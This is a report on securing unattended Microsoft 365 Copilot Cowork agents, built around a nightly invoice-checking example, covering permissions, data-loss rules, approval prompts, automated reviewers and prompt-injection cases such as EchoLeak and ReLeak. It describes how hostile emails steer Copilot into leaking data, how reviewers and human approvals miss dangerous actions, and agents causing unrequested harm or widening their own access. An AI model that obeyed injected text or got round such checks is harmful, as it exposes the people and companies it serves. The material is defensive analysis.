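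Entra also blocks every agent from permissions that give full control over user accounts, applications or role assignments, and an administrator can't override the block. Agents can't hold certain roles either, including Global Administrator and User Administrator. The roles Microsoft allows include Exchange Administrator and SharePoint Administrator, which together manage the company's entire mail and file services, so Microsoft's description of the allowed roles as "lower-privileged" understates their access. The blocks were also incomplete when Compass Security tested them, because it was able to give its test agent a permission to assign roles.

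Even without gaps, these blocks mainly protect the directory. They don't stop an agent from getting permission to read mail and files. With that access and permission to send mail, the invoice agent can do most of its potential damage.

### Does data loss prevention cover Cowork?

Data loss prevention (DLP) rules detect sensitive content and block certain uses of it. Microsoft's DLP rules for Copilot now also cover Cowork, but with large gaps. On 8 September, Microsoft (2026) listed this extension as in development, with general release planned for October. By 9 November, *Things to Know About Microsoft Purview* (Hoitingh, 2026) described it as in place. Purview is Microsoft's suite of data protection tools.

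A company can use the rules to stop Cowork from answering prompts that contain sensitive data, such as card numbers, or from using such prompts in web searches. It can also stop Cowork from processing files and emails with certain labels. The rule on labelled files matters most for overnight work, because the finance manager types the invoice prompt once and it probably contains nothing secret, while the sensitive material is in the files the agent opens later.

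That rule works only if someone has labelled the files. Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026) describes a planned control for content that Purview has classified as sensitive but nobody has labelled. Microsoft expects to release it in January 2027. Until then, Cowork can use an unlabelled salary spreadsheet if the manager can open it.

Microsoft listed further limits in April 2026, before it added Cowork. The rule on labelled content covered files in SharePoint and OneDrive and emails sent since the start of 2025, but not calendar invitations. Copilot could still cite a blocked file in an answer, although it didn't use the file's contents. Policy changes took up to four hours to apply, so an administrator couldn't rely on one to protect a file immediately from an agent that was already working. Some of this may have changed since,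 but in *Microsoft Purview Ignite 2026*, published on 1 December, Hoitingh still warned that DLP doesn't scan files uploaded to or linked in a prompt.

A company can also have a data loss prevention policy that doesn't block anything. Microsoft's *Learn about the default data loss prevention policy* explains that the ready-made policy for Copilot checks only prompts and starts in simulation mode, which logs matching prompts without blocking them.

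Blocking access to files can itself cause errors in an unattended run. *DLP for Copilot Adds Custom Access Messages* (Redmond, 2026) shows that when a DLP rule keeps Copilot Chat from opening a file, the user sees a message that some relevant content is missing because of company policy, but nobody reads that message at 02:00. If the current valve contract has a blocked label and an old draft doesn't, the agent might compare the invoice with the draft and send the supplier a wrong demand. The manufacturer should test the invoice run after any change to its labels or DLP rules.

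Microsoft is also testing a control that stops Copilot from processing emails from outside the company. According to Microsoft's *DLP to restrict processing external emails in M365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* (2026), the preview was due in June 2026 and general release is due a year later. The control would remove an easy route for prompt injection, but the notice doesn't mention Cowork, and an invoice agent couldn't do its job without reading suppliers' emails.

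### What permission to use mail allows

Even if the manufacturer restricts the agent to one mailbox and one site, the permissions to read and send mail go far beyond what it needs to ask three suppliers about three invoices. The permission to send mail would also let it email the company's customers, in the manager's name, that the bank details have changed. The permission to read mail covers emails from the bank and password-reset links from other services, which someone who steers the agent could use to get into accounts outside Microsoft 365.

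*Least privilege* is the principle that a program should have only the access its task requires. Choosing the smallest set of permissions helps, but there may be no single smallest set. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) checked this against the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish. For 29.8–33.3% of Microsoft Graph tasks, several sets of permissions would each be enough, and each allowed operations that the others didn't. For Google, this was true of only 3.2% of tasks. An administrator who wants to grant the minimum may therefore still have to choose which unnecessary operations to allow.

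A deeper problem is that a scope covers a kind of action, not a particular one. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bank transfer. A user wants to send $100 to Bob, but the bank can only ask whether the agent may make transfers. If the user agrees, the agent can send any amount to anyone.

Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension published in 2023, lets a program ask for more specific permission, such as to transfer a certain amount to a certain account. Sharma and colleagues object that each call then needs its own authorisation, with every value known in advance. The amount for "a quarter of my balance", for example, is unknown until the bank reports the balance. The user would have to confirm one technical request after another, and the researchers expect users to switch on automatic approval as a result.

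The objection is strongest for values the agent calculates as it works, but the extension could still be useful for fixed limits. If a mail service supported it, the manufacturer could request permission for the agent to email only its current suppliers. The agent could still send a supplier a wrong query, but it couldn't send the annual accounts to anyone else.

### Permission limited to one task

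Sharma and colleagues propose that the task itself should serve as the authorisation. In their system, PAuth, each service works out for itself which calls the task requires and checks the agent's calls against them. Their running example is the instruction to pay a quarter of a Citi credit card balance from a Chase account if the balance exceeds $1,000:

1. The user signs the text of the task, so the agent can't alter it, and both banks receive a copy.
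2. A language model at each bank translates the text into a short program. The model sees only the task and the list of available tools, so an attacker can't reach it through an email or a web page.
3. Ordinary software uses that program to work out which calls the bank should expect. Chase should expect one payment to the Citi card, for a quarter of the balance that Citi reports, and only if that balance is above $1,000. The authors call this description an "NL slice", where NL stands for natural language.
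4. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $1,200 in a signed "envelope", which records the number and where it came from.
5. The agent asks Chase to pay and passes on the envelope. Chase checks Citi's signature, calculates $300 and compares this with the request. If the agent asks for $301 or names another recipient, Chase asks the user.

The check works even if an attacker controls the agent completely, because the agent can't forge Citi's signature or change the task that Chase received.

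PAuth was tested on 100 tasks in banking, Slack, office work, travel and shopping, of which 44 required at least three calls and 26 required at least five. The test also included 634 calls that the tasks didn't require, such as ones that changed an amount or skipped a condition, and PAuth stopped all of them. With the original wording, 71 of the 100 tasks ran without PAuth asking the user a question. All 100 did after the vague ones were rewritten. For example, one task told the agent to add a new colleague to "the necessary channels", and the rewritten version named the channels.

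The 71 is closer to what a company could expect, since employees write vague instructions too. The paper acknowledges that its test tasks are favourable because they are mostly clear and self-contained. The 634 calls also came from altered versions of known tasks, not from an attacker who had studied PAuth to find a way around it. The results show that the checks work if the translation is right, but they are weaker evidence of how often it would be right in a real office.

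*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) takes a simpler approach. When someone assigns work to an agent, the system reads the task, calculates the required permissions based on the agent's role and the company's policies, and issues credentials for only those permissions. The paper points out that companies have traditionally given people access by role because nobody could adjust an employee's access for every task. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can adjust its access each time. Even a highly capable agent can't misuse a credential it never received. But if the task requires permission to send mail, withholding other credentials doesn't limit whom the agent can write to.

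### Tasks that nobody can specify in advance

PAuth would handle the invoice run poorly. To check a query about the valves, the mail service would need the prices on the invoice and in the contract. A language model has to extract both from documents, and PAuth cannot verify what a model extracts. It would put into the slice a placeholder that no actual value can match, so the service would send the manager three questions at 02:00.

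The PAuth paper suggests that the agent look up such values first and put them into the task text for the user to confirm. That doesn't help if the invoices arrive after the user has gone offline. It would be better to keep prices and suppliers' addresses in a purchasing database, from which the service could get signed values, and to use a fixed template for the query. The invoice would also have to arrive as structured data. PAuth is meant to leave no permission behind after a task ends, so a nightly run would need either a new signature every evening or a version of PAuth that accepts one signature for many runs.

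Open-ended work is harder still. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a research survey by Zhou and Zhang (2026), notes that the plan is often incomplete when the user hands over the task, because the agent discovers what it needs as it goes. An Autopilot told to keep a procurement process on track, for example, can't list next month's emails in advance. Zhou and Zhang add that permission can go out of date during the work. If a supplier's contact leaves, a message that was fine when the agent queued it may go to the wrong person.

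Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, accept that listing every allowed operation is infeasible and propose limiting which resources an agent can use instead. A user might let an agent edit proposals but not budgets, or read mail only from inside the company network. If the agent passes work to a second agent, the same or narrower limits apply to that agent. The system checks each request against a current record of who has delegated what to whom, so it can account for changes that a token issued earlier wouldn't reflect. Within these limits, the agent can work out its own plan, but it can also do things the user never asked for.

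Another difficulty is that a model often has to turn the user's words into permissions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls this circular if the model that receives the permissions also writes them, since a manipulated prompt could then make the agent grant itself more access. PAuth largely avoids this problem by having each service translate the user's words itself, without outside data. *Authorization Architectures* also suggests preapproved templates for common tasks, which are less flexible but easier to verify.

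Templates look like the best fit for the invoice run, which does the same thing every night. For a standing goal such as the procurement process, it is more realistic to combine limits on resources with approval for messages that leave the company. This gives up some precision, but asking for permission at every step would keep interrupting the agent. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) describes current practice as a trade-off between giving agents too much access and interrupting their work too often. The paper also notes that agents often choose a tool with broader access when a more limited one would do, so it isn't enough to offer both and rely on the agent to choose the limited one.

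### Who would enforce the limits

A limit on one task only works if the service that receives the agent's request checks it. PAuth needs a language model at every participating service, though this cost only $0.002 to $0.038 per task in the paper's tests. It also shows each service the text of the task. If a supplier's system took part in the invoice run, the supplier would learn that the manufacturer checks its invoices every night, and perhaps how the agent is supposed to handle errors.

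Services can adopt PAuth one at a time, but those that haven't adopted it don't check anything. For these, Sharma and colleagues propose a trusted proxy, a program that holds the OAuth tokens, checks each of the agent's calls and passes on the permitted ones. The service doesn't have to change, but anyone who breaks into the proxy gets the tokens.

*Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) uses a similar intermediary for a different problem. During a task, an agent may create a new account or obtain a new credential, which can give it more access than the user approved. The system withholds each new credential until it has checked what the credential allows. In the paper's tests, it accepted all 20 harmless sequences of actions and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. This protection also assumes that every relevant action goes through the intermediary. An agent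 with another route to the same service can bypass the check.

Task limits require every service to take part in enforcing them, which is a serious obstacle on the open web, where an agent may deal with dozens of unrelated companies. The obstacle is smaller inside Microsoft 365 because programs usually reach mail and files through Microsoft Graph, where Microsoft could enforce the limits for all its customers.

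The manufacturer can build a modest version for its own agent now. Instead of general permission to send mail, it would give the agent a tool that can only send invoice queries. The agent supplies an invoice number and the disputed amount. The tool looks up the supplier's address in the purchasing system, fills in a fixed template and sends the message with its own credential, which the agent never sees. Someone who manipulates the agent could still make it dispute a correct invoice, but couldn't make it email the draft accounts to a competitor.

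## Approvals when nobody is there to answer

A restricted mail tool limits who the invoice agent can email, but someone still has to decide whether a particular query should go out. Cowork leaves that decision to the user during the day, but at 02:00 the finance manager is asleep, so the company needs another way to make it.

### How Cowork asks for approval

In August 2026, Microsoft's *Get started with Cowork* listed the sensitive actions that trigger an approval prompt: payments, sending personal information to outside websites, sensitive submissions such as health forms and government documents, actions that involve other people (such as emailing them), and changes to accounts or stored files. Reading isn't on the list, so the agent can apparently search a finance manager's whole mailbox without a prompt.

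The prompt shows the content of an email, a Teams message or a meeting, but for other actions it may show only a summary of what Cowork plans to do. According to Microsoft's user guide, medium-risk and high-risk actions also carry a risk label, and the user can open the technical details. The label indicates how much impact an action could have, but it doesn't help the manager judge whether the agent has read the right contract.

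The user then has four choices:

| Choice | What Cowork does | How long the choice lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Send, Post or Create | Takes the action | This action only |
| Don't ask again | Takes the action and skips the prompt for similar ones | The current conversation |
| Approve All | Takes every action that is waiting for approval | The actions waiting at that moment |
| Cancel | Skips the action and continues with the rest of the task | This action only |

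Microsoft doesn't define which actions count as "similar" when a user chooses "Don't ask again". A manager who chooses it for a query to one supplier might be approving queries to all suppliers, or perhaps every email. A side panel lists the actions approved this way.

How long "Don't ask again" lasts also depends on what counts as a conversation. Keema (2026), in *I tried setting up scheduled tasks in Copilot Cowork*, found that each scheduled run opens a new conversation by default, but the user can have every run continue in the same one. An approval from Monday night should lapse before Tuesday's run by default, but if the runs share a conversation, it might last as long as the schedule does. Keema didn't test this, but a company should, because Microsoft advertises the one-conversation limit as a safeguard.

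### Waiting until morning

A query that waits for approval from 02:00 to 08:30 can go out of date. If the valve supplier sends a corrected invoice at 07:30, the manager may approve a query about an error that no longer exists. The agent can avoid sending it by checking the mailbox again first.

The queue also grows. At three queries a night, a manager who takes two weeks off comes back to 42 drafts. Checking each against its invoice and contract would take most of a morning, but the manager could approve them all unread in a minute or two.

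The user could schedule the task for office hours and answer the prompts as they come, provided the run starts when expected. Keema set a task for 08:00, and Cowork displayed the next run as 17:00 Japanese time. The nine-hour gap suggests that Cowork read 08:00 as UTC. Keema couldn't tell whether other users would have the same problem.

### Consent given at set-up

Microsoft wrote in the August version of *Get started with Cowork* that Copilot may ask for the required approvals while the user sets up a recurring task, "so the task can run unattended in the future".

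It is unclear whether this applies to the finance manager's account. The August page covered both work and personal accounts. Microsoft labelled some features on it, such as posting in Teams, as available only to work accounts, but did not label set-up approvals that way. By November, Microsoft had retitled the page for personal accounts, and the sentence about set-up approvals was gone.

The user guide for work accounts describes a weaker option, "Activate and run now", which users can choose when they activate a scheduled prompt. It starts the first run immediately so that they can watch it and approve its actions. Microsoft doesn't say in the guide that these approvals carry over to the second run, and its *Application card* says that approvals don't persist across conversations. A company can test this by scheduling an email to one of its own addresses, approving it on the first run and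 checking whether the second run sends it without another approval.

The range of actions is just as vague. The August sentence followed the list of sensitive actions and excluded none of them, so read literally, it would let a user approve payments weeks ahead. Microsoft probably didn't intend that, since it tells users on the same page to confirm the details before completing any transaction.

Advance approval also fits poorly with the *Application card*, in which Microsoft calls the approval system Cowork's primary safety mechanism and says that it "ensures no irreversible action is taken without explicit human consent". Consent given weeks earlier meets the wording of that promise, since a person did explicitly agree to something. But Microsoft bases the promise on a preview, and at set-up there is no email to preview. A manager who approves supplier queries on 1 June has agreed to a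 kind of action, but nobody has agreed to the recipient, amount or contract interpretation in the email of 22 June.

So advance approval satisfies the promise in substance only if the set-up fixes everything that matters, as with a weekly reminder that sends the same text to the same five colleagues. "Don't ask again" has a milder version of the same problem, because the user sees the first email but none of the later ones.

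### When an email starts the run

When incoming email triggers the agent, outsiders also control how often it runs. If a supplier's billing system malfunctions and sends the same wrong invoice 40 times, the agent could produce 40 approval prompts, or send 40 complaints if it has advance approval.

When a user creates an event-driven task, Cowork drafts the automation and asks the user to review and confirm it before it can run. After that, if the trigger fires dozens of times a day, the user has a strong reason to stop reviewing each resulting draft.

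The preview is less informative here too. An outsider's email can shape the reply, but the manager sees the reply in the agent's polite wording, which may make a suspicious request look routine. Anyone approving such a reply should open the email that prompted it.

Braintree's *Copilot Cowork can now watch for you. Here is what that changes* recommends starting with one trigger that the user already handles manually and reviewing the first few runs by hand. This should catch a badly written trigger, but it is less useful against a malicious sender, whose email may arrive after the user has stopped checking.

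### Four ways to get a decision

The manufacturer can make the agent wait for the manager, collect the manager's approval in advance, ask another person, or let an automated reviewer decide. An automated reviewer is software, usually built on a language model, that checks each action before the agent takes it. For the query about the €2,000 overcharge, the options compare like this:

| Who decides | Delay | Likely error | Who is accountable |
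|---|---|---|---|
| The manager, in the morning | 6.5 hours | Approves an outdated message, or a long queue without reading it | The manager |
| The manager, at set-up | None | Nobody notices a wrong contract or recipient until the supplier replies | The manager, for messages they never saw |
| A colleague on duty | Minutes, if there is one | Approves a plausible amount without knowing the supplier | The colleague for the decision, the manager for the task |
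| An automated reviewer | Seconds | Passes a well-written query based on the wrong contract | The manager, and whoever switched the reviewer on |

Microsoft tells Cowork users, "You are responsible for actions Copilot takes on your behalf." This leaves accountability inside a company largely unclear, particularly with Autopilot, where administrators can decide whether the agent's actions are approved automatically. A manager could be held responsible for a message the agent sent under a setting that someone in IT chose.

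Many companies already require a second person to approve large payments, and a colleague could approve an agent's actions in the same way, but would need to see the invoice and the contract to make a real decision. If the manufacturer gives a night-shift supervisor access to its supply contracts, one more person can see the prices it is trying to protect. Without that access, the supervisor can check little more than the tone of the email. Cowork also sends its prompts to the user, so the company would probably have to build this arrangement into its own agent.

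### Approval on a separate device

Another option is to send the request to the manager's phone, as Cowork's mobile app does. For agents in general, South recommends Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), which works like this:

1. The agent sends a request to the identity server, the system that signs users in and issues tokens. The request identifies the manager and the access the agent wants. It can include a short "binding message", such as "Valve invoice query, €2,000".
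2. The server gives the agent a request ID and an expiry time, and sends a prompt to the manager's phone.
3. The manager unlocks the phone, reads the message and accepts or refuses.
4. The agent either checks with the server at intervals or waits for the server to contact it.
5. If the manager has accepted, the agent gets an access token. If the manager has refused or the request has expired, it doesn't.

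The main advantage is that someone who has taken over the agent or the laptop can't press the button on the phone. However, the manager approves a token, and the binding message is only for the manager to read. The mail service doesn't compare it with the email the agent then sends. Until the token expires, an agent that got it for the valve query could use it to send something else within the token's scopes. The company could combine CIBA with Rich Authorization Requests to put the recipient and the amount into the permission itself, but the mail service would have to enforce them.

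CIBA doesn't help if the user misses the request because their phone is on silent. The request expires, and the company must have decided in advance what happens next. Treating no answer as a refusal delays the query by a few hours, while treating it as consent lets the agent run the query without anyone's approval.

### How carefully people read prompts

Even when someone is there to answer, an approval prompt is only useful if they read it. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, traditionally asked for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

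According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these permission prompts. That rate alone doesn't show that users are careless, because most commands are harmless. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which researchers replaced the text of one prompt partway through a coding session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

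Anthropic published these results to support its decision to replace most prompts with an automated reviewer, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, and people may be more careful with their own files. Still, the 13.6% result would have to rise a lot before prompts became a reliable safeguard.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) surveyed software practitioners and found that fewer than half (47.7%) believed they read permission requests carefully. One participant said there was "no way" to go through all of them. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks.

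Poorly designed prompts are part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run a set-up script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

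Cowork's email preview is better in this respect, because it shows the text the recipient will get. But the preview of the valve query doesn't show the contract, so the manager has to open that separately to check whether €42 is the right price.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested people outside the software industry on tasks closer to office work. The 113 participants supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. Participants worked under one of three systems:

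- One group approved or refused every action.
- Another group had an automated reviewer, which let 8 actions through and passed 10 to the participant.
- The last group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. Each rule was "allow", "ask" or "never".

The group that decided on every action blocked 60% of the unnecessary ones, compared with 54% for the group with the automated reviewer and 40% for the group with advance rules. The 20-point difference between deciding on every action and using advance rules remained statistically significant after correction, but the 14-point difference between the automated reviewer and advance rules did not.

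The advance rules did badly because participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day, and they then approved two thirds of the unnecessary actions they saw. Only 15 of the 148 unnecessary actions that went through in this group ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

The study was a simulation with nothing real at stake, and Yan recruited some of the rules group later, without random assignment. Even so, it suggests a problem for unattended runs. For sending or publishing information, 31 of 35 participants chose "ask". An agent running overnight would have to wait until morning for an answer, so many employees who set up rules would get the same queue of drafts as before.

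### Would fewer prompts help?

The usual advice for reducing approval fatigue is to ask less often and save prompts for risky actions. Some evidence supports this. In Anthropic's experiment, testers got worse as the prompts accumulated. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. And 76.6% of the practitioners surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* said they check requests to write, delete or gain privileges more carefully.

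However, people can reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, not because it is unsafe. The survey answers are self-reported. The testers also approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, when fatigue could not explain much.

Yan's results more directly challenge the idea that people review actions better when they see only a few prompts, mostly about real problems. The automated reviewer came close to that ideal. It forwarded all 7 unnecessary actions and only 3 necessary ones, so participants should have refused 7 of the 10 prompts. They still approved 46% of the unnecessary actions, compared with 40% in the group that had to answer all 18 prompts.

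Participants may have liked some of the extra actions. Nearly everyone approved a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, for instance. But excluding that call, the approval rates are still 40% with the automated reviewer and 32% with a prompt for every action.

Fewer prompts save time and may slow the decline in attention, but they don't seem to be enough to make people refuse a bad action. The user also needs to see why the action might be wrong. For the valve query, the prompt could show the contract price and the invoice price side by side, with a link to each document.

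### How often automated reviewers are wrong

Claude Code has the best-documented automated reviewer, which Anthropic calls auto mode. It checks each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. When an action is blocked, the agent looks for a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval, so an unattended run stops.

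In the experiment with paid testers, the reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It blocked 800 that a person had approved, while people blocked 6 that the reviewer would have allowed. Separately, the safety company Apollo Research attacked the reviewer with synthetic examples of harmful behaviour. The reviewer's miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic improved it.

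Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Users choose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

Other published figures are less favourable. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* reports that in Anthropic's earlier tests, the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of real cases where the agent had gone too far. On deliberately ambiguous tasks, a separate test found a miss rate of 81%, according to Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*

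The reviewer compares an action with what the user asked for, so a vague request gives it little to compare against. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the reviewer may allow risky actions when the user's intent is unclear or when it lacks context about the environment.

The invoice run would be difficult for this kind of reviewer. A mistaken demand for a corrected invoice isn't destructive, and it looks exactly like what the manager asked for. To find the mistake, the reviewer would have to read the contract and repeat the agent's work. The 89% figure for dangerous commands is therefore a poor guide to how many wrong invoice queries a reviewer would stop. The reviewer might also block correct queries, because every supplier is outside the company.

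This gap in the evidence matters more as automated review spreads beyond programming. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. The company's published results cover only Claude Code, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### A supplier address nobody foresaw

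Suppose the valve invoice arrives from an email address the manufacturer has never seen. It uses the supplier's usual layout and asks customers to send queries to the new address. The supplier may have hired a billing company, or someone may be impersonating the supplier. If the agent replies to an impostor, it reveals what the manufacturer pays for valves and confirms that someone there acts on such emails.

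If the agent waits for the manager, the new address appears in the preview at 08:30. If the manager looks at the recipient as well as the text, they can call the supplier on a number the company already has.

When a manager gives approval in advance, the wording determines what the agent can do. An agent told to "query any invoice that doesn't match its contract" can write to whoever sent the invoice, but one told to "send queries only to addresses in the purchasing system" has to hold the message if the sender's address isn't listed there.

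A colleague on duty can look up the supplier's usual address but probably won't know whether the supplier has changed it. The sensible decision is to leave the query until morning, so asking a colleague saves no time in this case.

Without a list of known addresses, an automated reviewer might not flag a reply to an invoice as unusual. Once the company supplies that list, ordinary software can compare the addresses more reliably than a language model can.

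For this task, the manufacturer would do best to combine advance approval with waiting. The manager approves queries in advance if they go to a known address, use the fixed template and dispute less than a set amount, say €5,000. The agent holds any other query until morning. On most nights all three queries leave at 02:00 and the manager has nothing to approve. When a query has a new address, its approval prompt is the only one waiting at 08:30, and it shows the old and new addresses side by side.

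The company could add an automated reviewer that can hold a message but never release one. If it missed a bad query, the manufacturer would be no worse off than without a reviewer, and if it held a good one, the supplier would hear about the €2,000 a few hours later.

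## How valid access gets misused: hostile content and agent mistakes

The impostor with the unfamiliar address was trying to trick a person into believing an invoice. An attacker can also target the agent, with an email that tells it to search the mailbox for other information and forward what it finds. This is called prompt injection, and it requires no password or stolen token because the agent already has valid access. The agent can also do similar damage by mistake, without any attack.

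### Why a model can't reliably separate data from instructions

In most software, a programmer writes the instructions in advance and the data arrives separately. If someone types "pay everyone double" into the name field of a payroll form, the program treats those words as a name and prints them on a payslip.

A language model receives instructions and data together in one long text, which contains the provider's standing instructions, the finance manager's task and the emails the agent has opened so far. Zhou and Zhang say this mixture is part of why agents are hard to control, because an agent chooses its next step from text that includes outside material. The software can put markers around an email and tell the model to treat everything between them as data. But the markers are text too, and the model has learned to follow them only most of the time.

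Better training makes crude attacks fail more often, but eliminating the problem is harder because the agent is supposed to let emails influence it. For example, "Please send queries to our new billing address" is phrased as an instruction, but in a genuine invoice it is also useful information. An agent that ignored every such sentence couldn't do the invoice run.

Zhou and Zhang suggest asking what each source has the authority to decide. In their example, a user has allowed an agent to send a report to the contact at a partner company. A trusted directory lists Alice as the contact, which settles a question the user left open. A retrieved document then contains an instruction to copy in Bob, which would add a recipient the user never allowed. Both texts are relevant to the task, and the model receives them together. In the invoice run, the agent may take the price of the valves from a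 supplier's email, but it shouldn't let that email determine who receives the manufacturer's contract prices.

### Three conditions for data theft

An attacker can trick an agent into leaking private data only if the agent can access that data, is exposed to malicious text, and has a way to send data out. The software developer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta" in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*.

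The invoice run has all three every night:

| Condition | In the nightly run | What the manufacturer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | 60,000 files and 45,000 messages, if the agent acts on the manager's behalf | Give the agent its own account, which cuts the files to 900 |
| Outside content | 80 new messages, including 12 suppliers' invoices | Very little, because reading invoices is the job |
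| A way to send data out | Permission to email anyone | Replace it with a tool that only sends invoice queries |

Reducing the private data helps but isn't enough, because the 900 remaining files are supply contracts, which a competitor would still like to see. Using the query tool to restrict how data can leave looks more promising, because an agent that follows instructions in a hostile email still can't use the tool to send anyone a contract.

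However, email is only one way data can leave. Any feature that contacts an outside server can send data to it, and a company that buys an agent may not know about all such features.

The three conditions also cover only data theft, not sabotage. An email can trick the agent into deleting contracts or dropping a justified query without getting any data out. This requires only that the email reach the model and that the agent have permission to change something.

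### EchoLeak, 2025

Researchers have shown several times that Microsoft 365 Copilot could leak company data in this way. The best-known early case is EchoLeak. According to the paper *EchoLeak* (2025), Aim Labs built a working demonstration of the attack and reported it privately to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May, so customers didn't have to install anything, and the details became public on 11 June.

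The attacker only had to send an email. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reported that the attack could extract any data in Copilot's context, meaning the information Copilot was using to produce an answer. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that in Aim's demonstration this included internal memos, strategic documents and personal identifiers, with no visible sign to the user or administrators. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw in a real attack.

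The researchers called EchoLeak a "zero-click" attack because the victim didn't have to open the email or click on anything. Published accounts differ on whether the victim had to do anything else. SiliconANGLE wrote that Copilot's automated processing was enough. In the account from Zenity Labs, which also researches attacks on Copilot, the user later asks Copilot about something like earnings reports, and Copilot retrieves the attacker's email together with real company data. Zenity's account is more specific and fits the way Copilot looks for relevant emails and files before it answers, so it seems the victim did have to use Copilot.

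Ravia (2025) warned in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, the discoverers' own account, that other chatbots and agents that retrieve documents in this way might have the same weakness.

### ReLeak, 2026

It did appear again in the same product. On 3 December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) disclosed three more zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. The team that found EchoLeak, now part of the network security company Cato Networks, also found these attacks.

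*An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) says that Cato reported the flaws to Microsoft between 29 July and 20 August. Each flaw used a different Copilot feature to get data out. Microsoft fixed the code-execution flaw on 17 September, the file-creation flaw on 11 November and the image-display flaw on 15 November. It rated the code-execution flaw critical, with a severity score of 8.6 out of 10.

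As with EchoLeak, the victim didn't have to open the attacker's email. They didn't have to approve any permissions either, according to Nexo Causal's *ReLeak* (2026), and the attack put confidential information from internal emails at risk. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) points out that the exposure could be wider because Copilot can also read chats and files. Cato knows of no real attacks that used the flaws, but an attack that leaves no visible sign could easily go unnoticed.

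Cato concluded that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. The company sells protection against this kind of attack, which gives it a reason to be pessimistic, but the record supports its conclusion. Zenity objected in 2025 that EchoLeak's techniques still worked even though researchers had known about them for one to two years. Microsoft stopped these three attacks by closing the routes that researchers had reported, but it did not remove the underlying weakness. Copilot then gained new abilities, some of which became new routes for attack.

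The last fix came between 87 and 109 days after Cato reported the flaw. A nightly job would have run at least 87 times in that period, while Microsoft and the researchers knew about the flaw but customers didn't.

### Could a scheduled run set off the attack?

All three ReLeak attacks required the user to ask Copilot for something. The request could be an ordinary work question, as long as answering it led Copilot to the attacker's email.

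A scheduled prompt is also a legitimate request, so it could probably have had the same effect as a user's question. This is an inference, because the published accounts describe a user asking Copilot a question and don't mention Cowork or scheduled tasks.

A schedule may make an attack easier. Someone attacking an ordinary Copilot user has to guess what the user will ask about and write an email that Copilot will retrieve for that question. But the invoice agent opens every new message at 02:00, so it will read any email the attacker sends. With an event-driven task, the attacker doesn't have to wait, because the email starts the run.

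One of the ReLeak attacks is less suited to an unattended run because data left the company only when the user's browser displayed Copilot's answer. No data would have leaked until the manager looked at the results in the morning. The other two attacks didn't depend on anyone looking at a screen.

In June 2026, the security company Varonis disclosed a flaw called SearchLeak, which Microsoft fixed the same month. According to Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026), it exposed emails, meeting details, private files and sign-in confirmation codes, but it needed one click from the user. A scheduled run at 02:00 wouldn't have triggered it, because nobody is there to click.

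The Next Web reports that SearchLeak has a severity score of 6.5 out of 10, which is lower because the attack needs a click. TechRadar's *Microsoft 365 Copilot can be turned into a one-click data theft tool* gives a score of 10, but The Next Web checked its figure against Microsoft's own record and the US government's vulnerability database, so 6.5 is more likely to be right. A company that runs agents overnight should look beyond the score to what triggers the attack, because if a request to the assistant is enough, the company's own schedule may supply one every night.

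### Filters that look for hostile text

The simplest defence is a filter that checks each email before the agent reads it. The filter is usually a model trained on examples of prompt injection. It estimates how likely the text is to contain instructions aimed at an AI, and the system removes or blocks any text that scores above a set threshold. A filter is easy to add to an existing agent, and legitimate tasks run as before unless the filter raises a false alarm.

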